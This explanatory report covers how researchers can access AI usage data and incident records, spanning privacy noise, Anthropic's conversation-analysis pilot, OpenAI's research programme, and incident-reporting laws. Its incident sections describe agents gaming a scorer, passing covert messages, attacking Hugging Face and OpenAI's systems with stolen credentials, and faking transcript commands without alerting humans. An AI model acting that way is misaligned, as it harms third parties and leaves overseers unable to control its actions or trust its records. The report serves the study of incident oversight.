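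Noise that hides a single user barely obscures the company's totals, so hiding a whole company takes far more noise. In the earlier example of four companies, Ash used 60 of the 100 units of compute. To hide Ash's contribution, the statistics office must allow for a change of 60 in the total. With an epsilon of 1, b is 60 and the standard deviation is √2 × 60, or about 85. Because the true total is only 100, the office would publish a negative amount of compute about 9% of the time. In practice it would need even more noise, because setting the sensitivity at exactly 60 would reveal Ash's figure. If the office instead set the sensitivity at a publicly announced limit of 100 units per company, the standard deviation would rise to 141.

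A larger epsilon reduces the noise only by giving up most of the privacy protection. Reducing the standard deviation of the noise to 5 requires an epsilon of 17, which allows one company's data to make a result more than 20 million times as likely. The noise is large relative to the total because there are so few companies. If 4,000 companies used 25 units each on average and none used more than 60, the total would be 100,000, and a standard deviation of 85 would be less than 0.1% of it.

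Jeremy Seeman and colleagues proposed a compromise for industries that a few large firms dominate in *Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per-Record Differential Privacy* (2023). An agency publishes a rule that gives larger firms a larger epsilon, instead of promising every firm the same one. With noise of 5 units, Dogwood, which used 2 units, has an epsilon of about 0.6, while Ash has the same 17 as before. More sophisticated versions let epsilon grow more slowly with a firm's size, but add more noise to the totals that large firms dominate. In either case, the biggest companies give up the most protection, and in AI, rivals most want those companies' figures.

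An older method multiplies each firm's figure by a secret random factor, for example one that raises or lowers it by about 10%. The Census Bureau long used such noise in its County Business Patterns, which count local firms and their workers, and must now find an alternative. For the four AI companies, changes of 10% could move the total by at most 10 units, so the total would remain useful. But Birch could still subtract its own 35 units and roughly estimate Ash's compute. The noise may be enough protection for a firm that only wants to hide its exact payroll, but a rough estimate of compute would still be useful to a rival planning its next training run.

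## Studying usage logs without reading them

Random noise can protect people in a table of numbers, but it is much harder to add to a written description of what they did. Anthropic instead uses Claude to read users' conversations with its Claude models, and researchers receive only counts and descriptions of large groups. The company introduced this tool in 2024 as Clio and now calls it Anthropic Insights. In 2026 it let three outside research groups ask the tool their own questions. The researchers never saw a conversation, which protected users' privacy but left the researchers unable to check Claude's answers.

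### From a question to a result

Suppose a sociologist wants to know what people ask Claude for after they lose a job. She writes a list of questions for Claude to answer about every conversation in a sample. Some are multiple-choice, such as whether the user has recently lost a job, and others are open-ended, such as what kind of help the user wants.

Claude reads each conversation and answers the researcher's questions about it, with instructions to leave out private details. For example, it might summarize a message that begins "Harlow's Bakery sacked me on Tuesday after eleven years" as "The user wants help challenging a dismissal."

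Software counts the multiple-choice answers. To sort the open-ended ones, it converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard method called k-means picks a set number of central points, assigns each answer to the nearest one, and moves each point to the middle of its group. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. One group, or cluster, might contain answers about challenging a dismissal, and another might contain answers about rewriting a CV.

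The tool drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. It needs both limits because one person could have a hundred conversations about the same dismissal. Claude then reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description. A model removes any cluster whose description still contains private information. In the 2026 pilot, Anthropic's staff also read every description before passing it on.

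Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. It categorized 94% correctly, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. They could not offer a mathematical privacy guarantee, such as differential privacy, because Clio produces free text. They instead applied several imperfect safeguards in sequence, and found no private information in the clusters Clio produced from 5,000 real conversations.

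When Anthropic staff use the tool to look for misuse, they turn off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised employees can trace results to individual accounts.

### The 2026 pilot

Anthropic began working with the three groups in February. It chose them because they had expertise it lacked, and because it already knew them and trusted them to cope with the problems of a first attempt. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the size of each study and the share of open-ended results that the company altered or removed.

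| | Stanford | Oxford | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How people work with AI | How people feel while using it | How much time coding agents save |
| Sample | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | About 250,000 Claude Code conversations |
| Clusters altered or removed | 1.9% | 3.33% | 1.8% |
| Conversations in those clusters | 4.28% | 3.85% | 2.96% |

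The samples came from April and May 2026. Anthropic included only people on consumer plans, leaving out its business plans and its API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own software. METR's sample included only users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. It spanned the release of a new Claude model so that METR could compare usage before and after.

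The researchers designed the studies but did not operate the tool. Anthropic's staff helped them phrase questions the tool could handle, and the company's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final versions. Each group first tried its questions on WildChat, a public collection of about a million chatbot conversations, where it could compare Claude's answers with the text. Anthropic then ran the questions on its own users' conversations and paid for the runs.

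Under the contracts, Anthropic could object to a finding only on grounds of privacy, confidentiality, misuse or accuracy. It says it shared most of the clusters that described misuse, and held back those that showed how users got around its safeguards. The researchers had about 60 days to analyse the results. Anthropic asked them to correct some descriptions of its methods. In August it published the same data they had received.

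Stanford's *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao et al., 2026) describes the removals differently from Anthropic, stating that Anthropic removed fewer than 5% of conversations for breaking its usage policies. A reader could take this to mean that the remaining data contain no misuse. Anthropic's account seems to fit the data better, because one of Stanford's clusters consists of users who pressured Claude to get past its refusals.

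### What the three groups found

Shao and colleagues asked 17 questions about 249,834 conversations. They found that 56% of the tasks people brought to Claude were consequential, meaning they affected outsiders, were hard to undo or could have serious consequences. The most consequential category, which includes contracts and regulatory filings, made up about 24% of legal and financial guidance tasks, compared with 12% of tasks overall.

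Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) overstates this result. It says that over half of Claude conversations involved consequential tasks, but that figure (56%) covers only the 66% of conversations that contained a task to assess. About 37% of all conversations involved consequential tasks.

In 72% of conversations the user directed the work and Claude assisted. Claude worked largely alone in 18%, though this share rose to 59% when people wanted presentation slides and fell to 5% when they wanted personal medical guidance. About half of all conversations contained what Shao and colleagues call friction, meaning anything that slowed the user down, such as a vague request or a fact Claude had made up. Users tried to fix the problem in 79% of those conversations. Challenging Claude's reasoning worked especially well, with a productive outcome 81.5% of the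 time.

In Oxford's early results, people were more positive when Claude was warm, and pushed back when it refused or disagreed. Cheerful users may also draw warmer replies, so this does not show that a warmer Claude would make people happier. Claude also rated its own warmth and the user's mood from the same text, so a bias in its ratings could account for part of the link between them.

METR had Claude estimate how long people's coding tasks would have taken without AI, then compared the estimates with the time the tasks actually took. Newer models appeared to save more time. Claude's estimates correlated with the times that developers had needed in an earlier study, which gives them some support but doesn't rule out a consistent bias. If every estimate were double the true time, the correlation would still be perfect, but the apparent speed-up would be twice the real one. Stanford published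 its full paper in November, but Oxford and METR were still working on theirs when Anthropic announced these results.

### Questions that produce false answers

A sociologist who sorts interviews into categories can reread a transcript when a category looks odd. METR's earlier *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) also used transcripts its researcher could read. The researcher checked 100 messages that the software had classified as typed by a person and found no obvious mistakes. The pilot's researchers could not check the logs of Claude's users this way.

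Claude will answer almost any question about a conversation, even when the conversation contains no evidence. In Anthropic's example, Claude is asked about each user's attitude to running, and might infer that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes it because reading is sedentary. If a question asks what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will report a fault in every one. Giving it a "nothing notable" option helps. Its descriptions also tend to be too negative. For example, it may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" or describe agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy".

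One of Oxford's questions apparently failed in this way. Anthropic strongly suspected that a wording mistake had produced misleading clusters, so it removed all the answers to that question. The 3.33% in the table does not count them. Anthropic's staff don't read conversations in these studies either, so they had to judge from the clusters. Their decision may well have been right, but outsiders can't check it because the published data leave those answers out.

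Testing the questions on WildChat did not prevent such mistakes. WildChat contains more casual and creative conversations than Claude receives, and Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some questions worked well there but gave misleading categories on Claude's data. Anthropic's own researchers refine their questions over many weeks. The outside groups could not, because every new round of results would have needed another privacy review.

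In its own test, the Stanford team compared Claude's answers to each question with human answers on only ten WildChat conversations. The answers matched 56% of the time at first, and the team reworded the questions until the answers matched every time. But if Claude answers a question correctly only 74% of the time, it still has about a 5% chance of getting all ten right. That chance is higher if researchers keep rewording the question until it passes on the same ten conversations.

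Classification errors distort the measured rate most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose agents get around a restriction in 1% of 250,000 sessions, and Claude correctly classifies 90% of the sessions with a violation and 90% of those without. It will catch 2,250 of the 2,500 real cases, but it will also flag 24,750 sessions that contain no violation. The measured rate will be 10.8%, nearly eleven times the true rate. Anyone who could read 100 of the flagged sessions would find that about 92 were flagged by mistake.

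If only 100 sessions per million contained a violation, a sample of 250,000 would include about 25 of them. A minimum cluster size of 50 would hide them completely. Tamkin and colleagues warn that the tool is not useful for finding rare behaviour and can't prove that something never happens.

The tool is most reliable for identifying what people talk about. Anthropic found that about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their cluster's description. It measured this only for topics, and tells researchers not to cite the figure for questions about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions. Even for topics, small differences in cluster size mean little, because two runs on the same data produce different clusters and about 10% of conversations cover several topics but count towards only one.

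### The privacy audit

Before publishing the clusters, Anthropic asked the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to try to identify people from them. The team had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more.

Anthropic worked from a threat model, a document that sets out which attackers and harms a system should guard against. The attacker in this one is a competent outsider who knows how the tool works, can search public records and has the best AI models. The attacker succeeds by linking a recognisable person to a conversation or learning a sensitive fact about them. Exposing a company's secret plans or a small group, such as a local congregation, also counts as success. Even narrowing the search to twenty people could do a lot of harm if the topic were leaving a partner, though it would do little if the topic were swimming.

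The team did not identify anyone, but it linked one cluster, with high confidence, to a popular open-source software project. Such a link is possible because a cluster description can repeat phrases distinctive to a tool that many people in the cluster use. Anthropic did not count this as a breach, since the link revealed nothing about any particular user. It still plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially and make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive wording. It will also try the team's linking method on future data before releasing them.

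Another small leak is acceptable under the threat model. Suppose a cluster contains 100 conversations, and the tool reports that users' frustration was low in 70% of them and medium in 29%. It withholds the figure for high frustration because the count is too small. Since the shares must add up to 100%, a reader can work out that frustration was high in exactly one conversation. Statistics offices prevent this by withholding a second figure, as with the compute tables.

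Anthropic considers the leak harmless unless it reveals something about an identifiable person. That is reasonable for 100 people asking about recipes. But if all 100 were caring for a relative with the same rare disease, someone who knew several of them might guess who was angry. Rounding to the nearest 10% would change the published figures to 70% and 30% and hide whether anyone was highly frustrated.

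A two-week audit by one team can't prove that the data are safe. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) ran their own copy of the tool with invented patients and showed that an attacker could sometimes extract medical details. They argue that the audit does not rule out their attack, partly because outside researchers and their acquaintances would know a study's design in advance. Anthropic considers such attacks possible, but far too difficult for the likely reward. The attack succeeded less often as the number of conversations grew, which supports Anthropic's view, but it still worked on a few of the invented patients in the largest sample. As the programme grows, Anthropic should have auditors test it against a dishonest insider as well as a stranger.

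### OpenAI's programme for economists

OpenAI opened a programme called the Economic Research Exchange in June 2026. Each project receives $25,000 for the lead researchers and $7,500 a month for an assistant, which comes to $70,000 over six months. Researchers sign a non-disclosure agreement and get access to approved data about how people use OpenAI's products. They cannot read users' conversations, which OpenAI (2026) says it will not share "under any circumstances".

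Anthropic ran its tool for its partners, but here the visiting researcher or the assistant must do the analysis. This should let an economist follow up a surprising result without asking the company for a new run. Economists could also use the data to study questions they can't answer with Anthropic's clusters, such as whether firms hire differently after their staff start using ChatGPT, provided they can link usage to hiring records.

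OpenAI keeps more control over what researchers study and publish. It favours proposals that fit its economics team's priorities and researchers who have already published on the topic. The priorities include awkward subjects, such as job losses and the market power of AI companies, but not safety. Researchers design and analyse their studies independently, but before publishing they must go through an agreed OpenAI review for accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". "Appropriate context" is vague enough that OpenAI could use it to argue at length over a paper it didn't like. Anthropic's contracts had no such clause.

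Applicants had less than a month to submit proposals. OpenAI lists 14 projects by 19 researchers in its first group. The researchers come from Harvard, Chicago and Berkeley, but also from Middlebury, a small American college, and Seinan Gakuin University in Japan. An open call is fairer than choosing among existing contacts, though OpenAI still decides which proposals to accept.

OpenAI's 2025 study with David Deming used a more restrictive method. Software removed personal details from ChatGPT messages, and five automatic classifiers sorted them into fixed categories. According to Annamalai and colleagues, OpenAI published only results that covered at least 100 users. To study users' occupations, the researchers used a data clean room, a protected system in which approved code can combine two datasets without showing anyone the individual records. Fixed categories leak less private information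 than written descriptions and are easier to count, but they can't reveal uses that nobody thought to list.

### Conversations that researchers can read

Public and donated conversations let researchers see exactly what the user and the model wrote. WildChat comes from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for their conversations, and LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where people try out different models. Tamkin and colleagues found that coding was common in both, as it was on Claude. But WildChat also had many requests for image-generation prompts, while LMSYS-Chat-1M had many attempts to test what the models could do or would refuse.

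Donation can produce a more useful sample, because researchers can ask donors what they wanted and whether the answer helped. Nicholas recommended in 2024 that AI companies build tools for donating conversations, and that lawmakers protect people who donate them, even if they have to scrape their own accounts. But people are unlikely to donate embarrassing or criminal conversations. Donors may also reveal other people's secrets, as the bookkeeper in the earlier example would if she donated conversations about her clients' finances.

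| Source | What it can answer | What it can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Insights | What large numbers of consumers ask Claude for, and roughly how the conversations go | How often rare events happen, or what business customers do |
| OpenAI's Exchange | How ChatGPT use relates to jobs, firms and schools | What users and the model wrote to each other |
| WildChat | Whether a question or classifier works on real text | What typical users do now |
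| Donated logs | What happened in a conversation and what the user thought of it | How common it is among people who did not donate |

Researchers can combine these sources. For example, someone studying friction in donated conversations could ask the donors whether they had been frustrated, to estimate how often Claude's ratings are wrong. She could then use Anthropic Insights to see whether the pattern holds among ordinary users.

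### Anthropic's control over the pilot

Anthropic chose the researchers, the sample and the tool, so the studies may not have been fully independent. Choosing familiar partners was reasonable for a trial, and other people can reanalyse the results using the published data, though they can't ask new questions. Anthropic now invites other researchers to express interest, but it has not said that anyone outside the company will choose among them.

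The choice of sample limits the findings more, because a researcher can't estimate how agents behave in companies from a sample without business customers. Anthropic's own researchers use broader data. *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) covers API traffic, tracks usage by the hour and adds a survey. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), on a subject close to METR's, draws on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions over seven months. Anthropic may owe its business customers more confidentiality, but it could ask some of them to take part.

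The tool is the most serious problem because it uses Claude to judge conversations in which Claude took part, and Claude may miss a mistake it already missed during the conversation. Anthropic could also run another developer's model and publish how often the two disagree. Disagreements would show which answers are doubtful, though both models could still make the same mistake.

The contracts protected the researchers' freedom to publish, and Stanford's finding that half of conversations ran into friction is unflattering to Anthropic. But none of the three projects was designed to measure how often Claude misbehaves, so the pilot provides little evidence of how Anthropic would treat a seriously damaging result.

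A physical reading room would let a few vetted people check Claude's answers against a random sample of conversations. If Claude were right 90% of the time, 200 conversations would be enough to measure its accuracy to within about four percentage points. One reader, spending 15 minutes on each conversation, could answer all 17 of Stanford's questions about them in 50 hours. To check Claude's answers about rare behaviour, the reader would also need a sample of the conversations Claude had flagged. Anthropic would have to ask users' permission first, because it has told them that nobody reads their conversations for this research. The users who agreed would not be typical of all users, but they would be much closer to Claude's ordinary users than the people in WildChat are.

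## Incident records

Anthropic's tool for studying usage drops small groups of conversations, so it misses the rarest things agents do, including the worst. To study those, researchers need the files that companies compile after something goes wrong. Some laws now require developers to report serious incidents to governments, but none gives researchers a right to read the reports.

### What belongs in the file

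In July 2026 the security firm Irregular told OpenAI that a test of OpenAI's models had gone wrong. The models had to hack a made-up target whose name happened to match a real web address. Irregular had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. A model broke into the real site and used login details it found there, according to OpenAI (2026).

A researcher would need several records to understand this incident. The agent's transcript shows its commands, their results and its reasoning. The instructions show that the testers had misinformed the model, which makes the break-in look more like a mistake than defiance. System logs show which machines the agent reached and when. Staff messages show who noticed, what they thought was happening and how long they took to act. Information about the victim shows how much harm the agent did and whose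 data it saw.

Incident records can contain working exploits and other people's secrets. Staff messages would interest opposing lawyers most, and engineers who expect a lawsuit will write less down.

### Denominators and near misses

Britain's AI Security Institute found 19 events in which models overstepped the limits of a test that began on 25 July. OpenAI says its model GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for two of them and another lab's models for the other 17. OpenAI doesn't say how many times the institute ran each model, so these counts don't show which lab's models overstepped more often. If the institute ran GPT-5.6 Sol 100 times and the other lab's models 1,000 times in total, the rates would be 2% and 1.7%.

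Incident rates should be calculated from the number of sessions someone checked, which may be far fewer than the number that took place. Suppose one company reports 12 incidents in 40 million sessions and another reports 4 in 2 million. Across all sessions, the rates are 0.3 and 2 incidents per million. If the second company checked every session but the first checked only a tenth, the first company found its 12 incidents in 4 million sessions, and its rate rises to 3 per million, above the second company's.

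Disasters are too rare to be the only measure of risk. A company that finds none in a million checked sessions can conclude only that the true rate is probably below three per million. Near misses are more common and show which safeguards are working. In one of the institute's events, GPT-5.6 Sol exposed a server containing attack code to the public internet. The setup didn't work, and there is no evidence that any real system contacted it, so a file limited to actual harm would leave this event out.

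### METR's six days at OpenAI

Earlier that month, OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a known flaw in a program and bring back a piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. Within days, hundreds of the agents were attacking Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets.

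OpenAI let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. The investigators had six days, over three visits, to answer seven agreed questions, such as which models took part, how the agents worked together and whether they hid what they were doing. The investigators could not query the main model behind the attack. They could describe the general terms of the arrangement, but OpenAI could redact anything else that wasn't already public.

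The best part of the investigation was a check on whether OpenAI had handed over enough transcripts. The company first provided about 80, then about 200 more that it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators also had the messages the agents had left for one another. They picked 100 at random, found 15 about the attack on Hugging Face, and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found the agents for only three of the 15, though OpenAI later traced six.

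The investigators told OpenAI that they might be missing important events. OpenAI did a larger check, concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity, and invited the team back. This time it supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for the message board's address. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact command behind 93 and a likely author for six more. To check whether the transcripts a company has picked are complete, a researcher needs a second record, made in a different way, to compare them with.

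METR had nearly complete data and established that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They were looking for a way to fool the program that scored their work, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that program worked. They often wrote that the attack was outside their task. The investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human.

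The participation rate depends on which agents are counted. The 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the agents OpenAI had launched, but over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began quickly joined in. The higher rate suggests that most agents would have taken part if they had found the board.

At least 96 of the transcripts used as evidence, or about 7%, contained faked commands, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The investigators found only small experiments that were easy to spot, but they could not rule out subtler fakes.

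### What the terms left out

The agreed period ended on 13 July, so the investigation did not cover the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. It also did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks an independent investigation should also examine the causes in training, and accepts that this could take weeks or months. An evaluator already working inside the company could start sooner.

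The ban on querying the main model mattered most for the seventh question, which OpenAI had added, about whether the benchmark itself contributed to the misbehaviour. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, and the transcripts show agents with such tasks searching for ways to cheat. Giving the same model only solvable tasks would show whether it still cheated. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented anyone from running that test.

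Most transcripts were too long for people to read, often millions of tokens each, so the investigators relied on AI agents to analyse them. They used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as had about 5% of the attackers. In one case, an attacker had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators never caught GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. They could have reduced this risk by having another developer's model repeat part of the work.

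OpenAI's redactions seem to have done less damage. The private version of the report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They say OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. The investigators' own caution is harder for readers to account for. They say they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

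A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where a copy of the report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* was posted, blamed OpenAI for the terms and called for "NTSB-level access". The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and doesn't need an airline's permission. No AI company had to give METR access. OpenAI deserves credit for supplying more data when the investigators showed they needed it, but another company could refuse after its own incident.

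### Reporting laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two of them, theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model, count only if somebody dies or is injured. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to produce such deception.

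The July attack did not trigger a mandatory report, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). The deception category comes closest to applying, because agents faked parts of their transcripts and ExploitGym tests hacking rather than deception. But the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and a company could easily argue that a few small fakes did not make a catastrophe materially more likely.

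Another gap in SB 53 is that it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer. If one of those models broke into a hospital's computer systems, California would encourage Anthropic to report it but not require it to.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition and compute threshold. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, gives developers less time than California but probably would not have covered the July attack either.

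The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and requires the developer to report serious incidents without undue delay. These include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. A voluntary Code of Practice adds deadlines, including five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. That category fits an attack like July's better than any in the state laws. But an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, and the Act mainly regulates models on the European market.

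Two bills in Congress go further. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) removes the requirement that stolen weights or loss of control cause death or injury. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the Act's four categories require no harm. Under the Act, OpenAI would have struggled to argue that it was in control of 700 agents attacking another company. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) covers attempts to evade oversight or gain unauthorised access. It is the only one of the five measures to define near misses, as cases in which serious harm was likely and only luck or an outsider prevented it.

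*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, supports both bills' reporting rules because the rules would cover models that a company uses only internally. Neither bill is close to becoming law. The FRONTIER Act has six sponsors from both parties and went to committee in July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The AI Incident Reporting Act has one sponsor, a Republican, and went to committee in June (LegiScan, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026).

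| Measure | Normal deadline | Who sees the reports | What others get |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services, and officials it chooses to share them with | Anonymous yearly totals from 2027 |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, and other government bodies | Anonymous yearly totals from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and Code | 2 to 15 days under the Code | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | No right to the reports |
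| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 72 hours | Commerce Department staff who need to know, and state attorneys general who opt in | Anonymous yearly totals for Congress and the president from 2028 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | 7 days | The Commerce Department and other agencies | Notices to congressional leaders |

The table's third column does not list researchers. California may share incident reports with its legislature, its governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the reports are exempt from its public-records law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. New York exempts its reports too. Yearly totals will help researchers little, because a total of three incidents in New York, for example, would not show whether impossible tasks, exposed passwords or something else caused them.

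Access to the reports alone would not solve this. California requires companies to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Companies don't have to report how many sessions they checked, and could describe the entire July attack in a paragraph.

### How pilots report mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction for approaching the airport. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

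The US Federal Aviation Administration asked pilots to report their mistakes, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

Suppose a pilot misreads a chart and descends too early. She sends NASA an account with her name and phone number on a detachable strip. Experienced pilots or air traffic controllers check it for urgent hazards and may call her with questions. NASA then returns the strip as proof that she reported, and keeps no copy of her name. Before adding the account to its public database, NASA removes names and anything else that could identify her. The database gives the month instead of the date and a six-hour period instead of the time. Anyone can search it, including researchers.

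The pilot gets limited immunity in return. The FAA may still find that she broke a rule, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence if she reported within ten days, the mistake was unintentional and she has had no violation in the past five years. It also cannot use her report as evidence against her. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and NASA passes reports about those to the authorities with the names attached.

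NASA has received more than two million aviation safety reports and says it has never revealed the identity of a reporter whose account qualified for protection. But the reports can't be used to measure how often a mistake happens, because nobody knows how many pilots don't report their mistakes. A rise in reports could mean that flying has become more dangerous or that pilots have become more willing to report.

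### How airlines pool flight data

A second system, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), solves the denominator problem by collecting data on ordinary flights as well as those with incidents. The FAA and the airlines started it in 2007. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, combines data from aircraft recorders with reports from airline staff. More than 40 airlines take part. The agreements limit use of the data to safety work and bar the FAA from using it to punish airlines or crews. A board of government and industry representatives oversees the studies.

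Suppose 3 in every 1,000 of an airline's landings at a certain airport are too fast. The airline can't tell from its own records whether its pilots or the airport's approach path is the cause. MITRE can tell it the average for all airlines at that airport without naming any of them. If the average is also 3, the approach path is the likelier cause. If it is 1, the airline should look at its training.

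AI companies could make the same comparison. If agents from every company used exposed passwords at a similar rate, the cause would probably be something common to all of them, such as how people store passwords. If one company's agents did so five times as often as the others, how that company trains them would be the first thing to examine.

ASIAS is much less open than NASA's database. Outside academics can't normally browse the airlines' data, so they depend on the board to choose the right questions. Collecting near misses also doesn't ensure that anybody acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then found, in data the government already had, that a helicopter and an airliner had come dangerously close on 85 earlier occasions, among about 944,000 commercial flights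 at the airport in just over three years.

### Where the comparison fails

Aviation has so many pilots and airlines that removing a name usually hides the reporter. Only a few companies build frontier models, so an average over all of them can expose one company's figure, as with compute. Serious AI incidents are also easy to recognise. If a database row described hundreds of agents attacking a site for sharing AI models, readers would know it was about OpenAI even with the name removed. The important question is whether the row reveals anything new about OpenAI, such as how many agents it runs.

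NASA also takes reports from individuals, while the AI laws rely mostly on reports from companies. An engineer who sees an agent misuse a password may want to report it even if her employer doesn't. SB 53 protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, but a failed break-in during a test may not meet either condition. A neutral body that accepted reports from individual staff and hid their names from their employers would cover more of these cases.

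The hardest problem is that companies may be punished for what they report. The FRONTIER Act would let a state attorney general both receive incident reports and sue developers who break its transparency rules, and its reporting section doesn't bar the attorney general from using a report in another case. Companies already face what Goyal and colleagues call a wave of litigation over harm from chatbots, and their lawyers will review every report with that in mind. Fines for failing to report help when victims or outside testers are likely to reveal an incident anyway, but they do little to make companies report near misses that no one else knows about.

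The AI Incident Reporting Act takes the opposite approach. Courts could not use a report against the company that filed it, and governments could not use it to regulate or punish that company, except to enforce the reporting rules or deal with a danger to the public. A plaintiff could still win with evidence from elsewhere. This protection is broader than what pilots get, because it would cover a report on a disaster as fully as a report on a near miss. Companies need an incentive to report near misses, but the public has little to gain from protecting reports on disasters, which are usually hard to hide.

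After July, anyone who studies AI incidents has to consider that the agent, unlike a plane, may have altered the record. They should compare the agent's transcript with logs it could not access.

### A file researchers could use

A useful research file would ask every company for the same fields. The July attack shows how an entry might look.

| Field | How to record it | The July attack |
|---|---|---|
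| Date | Quarter | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Setting | Test, internal use or public product | Internal test |
| Model | Released or unreleased | Both, mostly unreleased |
| Event | One or more standard codes | Unauthorised access; faked records |
| Causes | One or more standard codes | Impossible tasks; poor isolation; exposed passwords |
| What ended it | Safeguard, staff, victim or chance | Many runs ended; the victim then cut off access |
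| Size | Numbers of agents and victims | About 700 agents; at least one victim |
| Exposure | Similar sessions run, and how many the company checked | Tens of thousands run; number checked unknown |
| Completeness | Share of relevant activity in the records | Just over 90% of message-board activity |

The size field helps prevent the common mistake of confusing the number of attackers with the number of incidents. The July attack was a single incident with about 700 attackers, so counting attackers would give a very different rate from counting incidents. The field for what ended an incident separates near misses that a safeguard stopped from those that ended by luck. A company with many near misses that ended by luck is in more danger, even if neither kind did any harm.

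Dating incidents only by quarter makes the less famous ones harder to recognise, but it also hides whether incidents cluster after a model's release. The file could add the model's age at the time of the incident as a range, such as less than a month or one to six months. Researchers who need exact dates could use them in a secure enclave, along with the transcripts, system logs and staff messages. Records should identify victims only by type, such as "software company", and leave out working exploits.

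The cause of an incident is the field a company is most likely to misrepresent, since it would rather blame a contractor's configuration than its own training. Two people from outside the company should code each incident independently, using the underlying records, and publish how often they disagree. They should be able to choose several causes for one incident, because removing the impossible tasks, isolating the agents properly or revoking the exposed passwords might each have prevented the July attack.

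Exposure, the number of similar sessions, should be handled separately because it is the commercially sensitive part. If the public entry for July gave the exact number, rivals would learn how much testing OpenAI does. The public file could give a broad range, and researchers in the enclave could use the exact number to calculate incident rates.

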